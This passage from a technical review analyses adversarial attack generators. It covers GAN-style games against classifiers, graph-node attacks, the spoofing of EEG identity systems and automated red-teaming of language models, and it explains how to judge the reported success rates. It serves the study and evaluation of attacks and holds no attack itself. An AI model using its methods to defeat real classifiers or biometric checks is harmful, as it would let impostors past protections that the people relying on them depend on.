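Christofferson and Yanez also describe a 2018 finding by Li and colleagues that GANs are more likely to converge when the discriminator is optimal. An attacker may not want an optimal discriminator, however, because in the worked example it cut the success rate to 52% when the attack and realism terms had equal weight, or to 42% if the attacks looked like no real data. An attacker may therefore have to choose between stable training and a generator that exploits the discriminator's weaknesses.

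All of these results are local. They describe what happens close to a suitable point and do not guarantee that training from random weights will get there. Gidel and colleagues also note that gradient training can settle at points that are not Nash equilibria, and they know of no method based on gradients alone that prevents this.

### When attacker and classifier have no fixed equilibrium

If the target learns, there may be no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one choice. Suppose a classifier can be trained to resist either of two attacks but not both. The table gives the success rates.

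| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 10% | 90% |
| Attack 2 | 90% | 10% |

Against classifier A, the attacker prefers attack 2. The defender then switches to classifier B, the attacker returns to attack 1, and the defender goes back to classifier A. No pair of choices is stable, so this game has no pure equilibrium.

It does have a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses at random with equal probability. Attacks then succeed 50% of the time, and neither player can improve on that by changing its own probabilities.

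Only some networks can mix strategies in this way. A generator that receives random noise can produce attack 1 for some noise inputs and attack 2 for others. AdvGAN's generator receives only the image, so it always makes the same change to a given image. An ordinary classifier cannot mix either, because it always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models generate words partly at random, so they can mix in either role. The equilibrium theorem for Adversarial Example Games avoids the problem of classifiers that cannot mix by assuming that the average of two available classifiers is also available.

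Training can approximate a mixture by keeping old opponents. Vandenhende and colleagues do this with one saved copy of the initial generator. If they also kept copies from later rounds, the classifier would have to resist a range of past attacks as well as the latest one.

Training may not reach an equilibrium even when its properties are known from theory. Self-RedTeam's defender still gave many unsafe answers after self-play, although the theorem for that system rules out such answers at equilibrium.

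### Stopping when the discriminator guesses

One popular rule, borrowed from ordinary GANs, is to stop training when the discriminator can do no better than guess at random. *EVAX* (Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, 2022) states this rule for a security system presented at MICRO, a computer architecture conference, and describes the stopping point as a Nash equilibrium.

EVAX detects programs that steal data by exploiting how a processor works internally. Its generator is a deep network that turns random noise and the name of an attack type into 145 synthetic readings of a processor's performance counters. The discriminator has a single layer, like the detector that would run on the chip. The discriminator learns to accept real readings with the correct attack type, and to reject generated readings and real ones with the wrong type. The detector learns from the generated readings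 afterwards and is not part of the game.

A discriminator may be able only to guess even when the game is not at equilibrium. In the circling game with payoff $\theta\varphi$, the discriminator's weight $\varphi$ passes through 0 twice in every loop. The discriminator then gives the same output for every input, so it can only guess. But $\theta$ is furthest from 0 at those moments, so that is when the generated data differ most from the real data.

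An equilibrium with a guessing discriminator doesn't guarantee realistic data either. Suppose real readings are equally often $-1$ and $+1$, while the generator always produces 0. A single-layer discriminator outputs $S(wx + b)$, where $S$ is the sigmoid function. Any weight $w$ that improves its score on $+1$ worsens its score on $-1$ by more, so the best setting is $w = b = 0$, which gives an output of 1/2 everywhere. The generator then gains nothing by changing its output, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but anyone could separate the generated data from the real data by checking for zeros. Single-layer discriminators like the one in EVAX are particularly prone to this problem.

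The rule also fails for attack generators because, as the worked example showed, a perfect discriminator still detects a surplus of attacks at the optimum. If the discriminator can only guess, the generator has copied the real data and produces attacks no more often than they occur in that data.

Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues don't rely on the rule themselves. They say that a Nash equilibrium is hard to reach, and that the two losses do not show when training has finished, because one player's improvement raises the other's loss. They instead use a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of counter readings rises and falls together. For real readings $B$ and generated readings $G$ of the same attack type, they compute

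$$L_{GM}(B, G) = \frac{1}{4\alpha N^2} \sum_{i,j} \big(GM(B)_{ij} - GM(G)_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of readings and $\alpha$ is a constant. They start collecting generated data when this value is about 0.1. By then, the generated readings share the correlations of a real attack but can have quite different values.

This measure suits detector training better than an equilibrium would. A detector needs unfamiliar variants to learn from, and a generator that had copied the known attacks perfectly would only produce more of the same. But matching correlations do not prove that a real program could produce the readings. Nobody can check by running a generated attack, because EVAX generates only the readings, not a program.

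### Signs of failed training

Cycling is hard to see in the losses, which may look steady while the players keep changing strategy. Liu and Hsieh describe how a discriminator can learn to recognise one adversarial pattern, after which the generator finds another, and the game never stops. A more reliable test is to save attackers from earlier rounds and run them against the latest target. If an attack from round 3 fails in round 6 but works again in round 9, the target has lost robustness it had gained.

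A direct test for equilibrium is to freeze every player except one and keep training that player. If it improves a lot, the game was not at equilibrium. Testing only the final attacker against the final defender can miss this. AdvGame's attacker rarely beat its own defender, but a new attacker trained against that fixed defender might do better.

A collapsed generator produces only a few kinds of attack. Liu and Hsieh report that the generator in an AC-GAN can ignore its noise input and produce one fixed image for each label. Against a frozen target, collapse can go unnoticed because a single reliable weakness is enough for a high success rate, as in TriPlay-RL's ablation. Researchers therefore need to measure variety separately and test the attacks on models the generator did not train against.

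One player can also overpower another. If the discriminator is too strong, it gives almost no useful feedback about realism, so the generator may follow the attack loss alone. If it is too weak, the generator can make obvious changes without a penalty. In GraphAttacker's tests, the generator either mostly copied the graph or changed too much of it, depending on the balance of updates. A defender that is too strong causes a similar problem in language-model training with GRPO. If all of an attacker's attempts fail and earn the same reward, the attacker stops improving even if the defender still has weaknesses.

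## What the reported success rates show

A generator can fool its target model often even if the training game never converges, so researchers mostly judge these systems by their attack success rates. The reported rates run from under 10% to nearly 100%, but papers differ in how many tries the attacker gets, what counts as a similar input, and which model the attack has to fool. They also compare their attacks with different simpler methods.

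### How many tries the attacker gets

Suppose an attack works 10% of the time and each try is independent of the others. The chance that 20 tries all fail is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, so at least one succeeds 88% of the time. For a success rate $p$ per try and $k$ tries, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

| Success per try | 10 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% |
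| 5% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

Extra tries also hide differences between methods. An attack that succeeds on 20% of single tries works twice as often as one that succeeds on 10%, but after 20 tries their success rates are 99% and 88%. If the weaker attack gets 20 tries and the stronger one gets five, the weaker one looks better, at 88% against 67%.

AdvGAN made one try per image, AdvGame's attacker made ten per request, and GraphAttacker made up to 20 per node. If tries were independent, a 19% success rate on each of 20 tries would be enough to produce GraphAttacker's 98.4% against the GCN on Cora. The real rate per try could be much higher, because many attacks may have worked the first time.

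The formula overstates how much repeated tries help when the tries are alike. If an attack always works on one input in ten and never on the rest, 20 tries per input still give a 10% success rate. AdvGAN's trained generator makes the same change to a given image every time, so trying again doesn't help. A generator that also receives random noise can benefit from more tries, but only if the noise changes the attack enough to affect whether it succeeds.

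Failed attempts also matter more when the target's operator can see them. An attacker with a private copy of the target can test 20 inputs and submit only the one that works, but an attacker who has to test on the live system may trigger an alarm or lose access before finding it.

A success rate counts each attack once, however much computation it took. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a one-pixel attack that evolves 400 candidate changes over as many as 100 generations, or up to about 40,000 queries for one image, while a generator produces its attack in a single forward pass. A fair comparison would therefore fix the number of queries or gradient steps as well as the number of final submissions.

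### Three meanings of similarity

An adversarial example should resemble a normal input, which can mean that it is close to the original input, is plausible as real data, or still has the same true label.

An input can pass some of these tests and fail others. A 3 redrawn as a convincing 8 is plausible but far from the original, and its label is different. A photograph moved one pixel to the left is plausible and keeps its label, but its pixel values may change a lot. A digit covered in faint static stays close to the original and keeps its label, but it is implausible because no scanner would produce it.

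| Check | Close to the original? | Plausible as real data? | Same true label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Yes, by that norm | No | Only if the limit is small enough |
| Similarity discriminator | Only if it learns from a single original, as in GraphAttacker | Partly, as far as it has learned | Only indirectly, if its training data depend on the class |
| Degree test | No | One property of the whole graph | No |
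| Human pair comparison | No | Yes | No |
| Language-model judge of meaning | In meaning, but not in wording | No | Yes, if the judge is right |

How close an adversarial example is to the original image depends on the choice of norm. For example, the one-pixel attack can turn a black pixel white, which is the smallest possible change by the number of pixels but the largest possible by the $L_\infty$ norm.

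In AdvGAN's human study, workers only chose which of two photographs looked more realistic, so their answers could not show whether the attack had changed what the image depicted. If it had turned a dog into an owl that looked as real as the original photograph, workers would still have chosen the owl about half the time. The study's small limit on pixel changes makes this very unlikely. In the adversary critic study, people instead named the digit they saw, which directly tests whether the image kept its label.

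Researchers testing language models have to use one judge to check whether an attack preserves meaning and a separate one to check whether it succeeds, as TriPlay-RL does. An error by either judge can cause a failed attack to be reported as a success.

### When a change to a graph changes the right answer

People can identify an altered digit by looking at it, but they cannot do this for a node in a large graph. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by using synthetic graphs, for which they can calculate the best possible answer.

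Each of their graphs has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they are in the same class and 0.15% if they are not. A node therefore has about four links on average, as in Cora, mostly to nodes of its own class. Each node also has 21 numerical attributes, drawn from a bell curve whose centre depends on the class, so the attributes distinguish the classes better when the two centres are further apart.

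Because Gosch and colleagues know these probabilities, they can use the Bayes-optimal classifier as a reference. This classifier picks the more likely class given the links and attributes. If an attack changes its prediction, they treat the node's true class as changed, so a model whose prediction also changes has not made a mistake.

A few links can be enough, as a short calculation shows. A link to a node of class A is $0.63/0.15 = 4.2$ times as likely if the new node is also in class A. Suppose the node has three links to class A and one to class B. One A link cancels the B link, and the other two give odds of $4.2^2$, or about 18 to 1, in favour of A. Two new links to class B bring the odds back to even, and a third makes B about four times as likely as A. Only informative attributes can delay this.

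Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs for each level of attribute information and added a new node to each graph 1,000 times. They then linked each new node to nodes of the other class. The table gives the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed. The first column gives the reference's accuracy when it can use only the attributes.

| Accuracy from attributes alone | 1 new link | 2 new links | 3 new links | 4 new links | As many as the node had | Two more than it had |
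|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.8% | 14.3 | 35.9 | 58.5 | 76.5 | 75.7 | 100 |
| 68.4% | 9.1 | 25.7 | 46.8 | 66.6 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 83.4% | 4.4 | 14.1 | 28.8 | 47.0 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 97.5% | 0.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 24.8 |

With moderately informative attributes (second row), three new links changed the right answer for nearly half the nodes. Researchers commonly allow attacks of this size. GraphAttacker's budget of 5% of all links permits hundreds of changes on Cora, and an attack on an average paper needs only six changes to reach the last column. Some attacks counted as successes may therefore have changed the right answer as well as the model's answer.

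A degree test does not prevent this. An attacker can remove a link between papers A and B on neural networks and another between papers C and D on genetics, then link A to D and C to B. Every paper still has the same number of links, so the degree distribution is identical, but the new links join papers on different subjects. Gosch and colleagues point out that repeating such swaps can rewire an entire graph without changing its degrees.

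#### Models that resist too much

The reference also reveals the opposite error. A model is over-robust if it keeps its old answer after the right answer has changed. Gosch and colleagues measure how many link changes a model withstands, relative to the node's number of links. They calculate this average once in the usual way, $R(f)$, and once counting only changes that leave the reference's answer the same, $R(f, g)$. The over-robust share is

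$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f, g)}{R(f)}$$

If a model's prediction for a node stays the same after as many link changes as the node has links, but the correct answer changes after 70% of those changes, the over-robust share is 30%.

For a GCN on graphs with weak attributes, 30.3% of the measured robustness was of this kind under a deliberately weak attack, which linked each node to the most similar nodes of the other class. Under NETTACK, a stronger attack that changes the model's answer sooner, the share was still 11.4%. Adding label propagation, which passes the known labels of other nodes along the links, reduced the share under the weak attack to 20.9%.

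Adversarial training usually gives every altered input its original label, so if the alteration has changed the right answer, it trains the model to give a wrong one. A low attack success rate can then result partly from the model ignoring useful evidence. A classifier that always matched the reference would have neither adversarial nor over-robust examples, and Gosch and colleagues prove that in their setting this kind of robustness does not reduce accuracy.

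#### How far the result carries over

On the real citation graph Cora-ML, a GCN's prediction for papers with only one link typically stayed the same through more than ten changes by a weak attack. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most resistant predictions are over-robust. They cannot confirm this because nobody knows the optimal classifier for real papers. The words in those papers may be more informative about their subject than the synthetic attributes are.

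Whether an attack changes the true class depends on what the label describes. If an attacker adds false citations to a paper on neural networks, its subject stays the same. The optimal classifier changes its answer because the evidence now favors a different class, so the attack has misled even the best possible model. This is still a harmful attack for a security team, but it isn't evidence of a flaw in the particular model. In other cases, the links are part of what the label describes. If someone takes over an ordinary social media account and uses it for malicious activity, its new links are a good reason to classify it differently.

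Some existing comparisons are still useful despite this problem. Gosch and colleagues found that models ranked in the same order under strong attacks whether or not the measure accounted for changes in the right answer, but that the ranking could change considerably under weak attacks.

### Which model the attack fooled

A success rate can be measured on the model the generator trained against, on a surrogate, or on a target not used in training. When AdvGAN used static distillation, its attacks rarely fooled the real CIFAR-10 classifiers, which success rates on the surrogate alone would not have shown.

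Running an attack for more steps against one model can reduce its success on others. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an experiment with the basic iterative method, which repeats small FGSM steps. As the number of steps grew, the method's success rate on other models fell, while that of a version with momentum levelled off. The researchers who introduced the momentum version concluded that the basic method overfits the model it attacks. A generator trained for thousands of steps against one frozen network can overfit in the same way, so the version that scores best on that network may not be the most useful against others.

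Tests on defended models also differ in whether the attacker trains directly against the defended model or reuses attacks made for an undefended one, as Xiao and colleagues did in AdvGAN's main tests.

In those tests, Xiao and colleagues evaluated iterative adversarial training as well as adversarial training on FGSM examples, for every target model and in both the semi-whitebox and the black-box comparison. Wiyatno and colleagues mistakenly write that the adversarial training included only FGSM examples, although their review lists PGD training among the defences one paragraph earlier. Their caution about how far the results generalise is still reasonable, because the attacks were made without knowledge of the defence.

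Another weakness of the black-box comparison is that AdvGAN had more access to the target model. For MNIST, Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN's surrogate on model B's outputs, but made the FGSM and optimisation-based attacks on model A and tested them on defended versions of model B. AdvGAN succeeded 10.3% to 12.2% of the time, while the other two attacks succeeded 2.4% to 3.5% of the time. Some of AdvGAN's lead probably came from its access to model B, because the other attacks had to transfer to a different architecture as well as get past the defence. A fairer test would run the other two attacks on the same surrogate.

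Earlier defences show why direct attacks matter. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's confidence scores, was once a leading defence, but Carlini and Wagner broke it within a year. Several defences accepted at a major machine learning conference in 2018 also failed soon afterwards. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, those defences relied on gradient masking, which hides useful gradients without removing the model's errors. A generator that learns through masked gradients will fail, and its low success rate could be mistaken for robustness. Adding an attack that needs no gradients helps to expose the masking.

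### Does the game beat a simpler search?

Training three players is worthwhile only if it works better than a simpler method. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (Tapal and Bagley, 2026) compares a three-player game with two other attackers on the same task.

The targets are systems that identify people by their EEG, the electrical activity of the brain recorded by electrodes on the scalp. The main system measures how the signals at different electrodes vary together and compares the result with an average from the person's enrolled recordings. It accepts a recording if the two are similar enough. The threshold is set so that the system rejects about 10% of the person's own enrolled recordings. The attacker alters a recording of somebody else so that the system accepts it.

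All three attackers had 1,000 iterations:

- The bandit chooses among eight ready-made alterations, such as adding noise, shuffling segments or mixing one electrode's signal into another's. It has no neural network.
- The variational autoencoder (VAE) is a generator that compresses a recording into 32 random numbers and turns them into a change to the signal. It learns by reinforcement learning.
- The surrogate-gradient GAN trains a similar generator against a discriminator and a frozen surrogate of the identification system.

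The bandit keeps the average reward $\hat{\mu}_a$ for each alteration $a$ and the number of times $N_a$ it has used it. At step $t$ it picks the alteration with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_a}}$$

The second term raises the scores of alterations the bandit has rarely tried. At step 100, an alteration with an average reward of 0.4 after 50 uses scores about 0.83, while one with an average of 0.1 after five uses scores about 1.46, so the bandit tries the less-used one again.

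The methods run for the same number of iterations but have different access to information. The bandit and the VAE receive only the system's decision to accept or reject each recording and the size of their own change. The GAN's surrogate has far more information, because it trains beforehand on enrolled recordings, the stored averages and the similarity scores between them. The bandit has a different advantage, because its designers chose eight alterations that each affect a different property of the signal, while the generators have to learn which changes are useful.

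The table gives the percentage of altered recordings that the system accepted. The "unaltered" column shows how often it accepted another person's recording with no attack. The last three columns are for a second type of system, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary between each person and everyone else.

| Recording condition and dataset | Unaltered | Bandit | VAE | GAN | SVM, bandit | SVM, VAE | SVM, GAN |
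|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid images, Zhang | 10.3 | 13.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 18.8 | 20.4 |
| Rapid images, Won | 11.1 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 19.2 | 19.5 |
| Rest, eyes open, Wang | 81.8 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 81.3 | 75.4 | 76.6 | 76.5 |
| Rest, eyes open, COG-BCI | 89.6 | 85.7 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 84.1 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| Imagined movement, Cho | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imagined movement, Lee | 7.4 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

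On the recordings of people watching rapid images, the bandit clearly beat both generators against the main system, where the generators did worse than an attacker who changed nothing. Against the SVM, both generators had success rates near 20%, while the bandit's was near 1%. Tapal and Bagley conclude that searching a few fixed alterations is more efficient against a simple geometric rule, but that generators can fool a learned boundary with changes outside that list.

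The limit of 1,000 iterations probably explains much of the generators' failure. A rapid-image recording has 5,184 values and the VAE's first hidden layer has 256 units, so that layer alone has about 1.3 million weights to learn, while the bandit has only eight averages. The result shows which method learns faster, but not which would be stronger after a million iterations.

The generators' success against the SVM also varied widely between people. On the Won dataset, the VAE's success rate averaged 19.2% over 15 people, with a standard deviation of 38.5 points. That is close to the largest spread possible for this average, and roughly what would result if the attack almost always worked for three people and almost never for the other 12. The successful changes were also large, at 32% to 48% of the original signal's magnitude.

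#### When doing nothing works as well

The resting recordings have the highest success rates in the table, but none of the attacks did better there than an unaltered recording. The GAN succeeded 88.3% of the time, while the system would have accepted 89.6% of those recordings unaltered, so the GAN's rate is not evidence of a strong attack. Tapal and Bagley rightly attribute these high rates to a failure of the identification method, not to the attacks.

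Tapal and Bagley measured the correlation between the predictions of the GAN's surrogate and the scores of the real system. For the SVM on resting recordings, it was between −0.20 and 0.20, so the surrogate had learned almost nothing about its target. The generator trained against this surrogate still had success rates above 75%.

The study does not isolate the effect of the discriminator, because the GAN also differs from the VAE in its feedback. But the two had similar success rates in most tests, so there is little sign that the extra players helped. By the end of training, the discriminator could hardly tell real recordings from altered ones. Tapal and Bagley warn that this does not make the alterations undetectable, since the generator had learned to fool that particular network. They recommend testing with a separate detector trained on finished attacks.

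#### Counting the cost of training

AdvGAN's reported run times leave out training, which also affects the comparison. If training took an hour, the generator would save time over the optimisation-based search, which takes three hours per 1,000 attacks, after about 330 attacks. It would have to produce about five million to save time over PGD, which takes 0.7 seconds per 1,000.

An attacker who needs a few thousand examples and has the target's gradients is better off with PGD, unless the generator offers something else, such as more realistic inputs or attacks that transfer better. If the owner retrains the target, the attacker may have to retrain the generator too. A generator is more useful when queries to the target are expensive or visible, because once trained it can produce examples without querying the target.

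### What a convincing test would report

- The success rate of unaltered inputs, scored in exactly the same way as the attacks.
- The number of tries, queries and gradient steps for every method, along with the total training time, including any surrogate.
- Separate results for closeness, plausibility and the true label. For images and text, people should label a sample of the successful attacks without knowing the original label.
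- Separate success rates for the model used in training and for unseen models. For a defended model, the generator should also train directly against it.
- A comparison with the best simple search that has the same access, size limit and budget.
- Several training runs from different random starting weights, with the spread between them. Testing one generator on 10,000 images gives a precise rate for that generator but says nothing about how the next run would turn out.
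- Results with each player removed or frozen in turn, while the generator gets the same number of updates. Without the discriminator, the test should measure realism as well as success. For a target or surrogate that learns, the comparison should be with a frozen copy that still supplies feedback.
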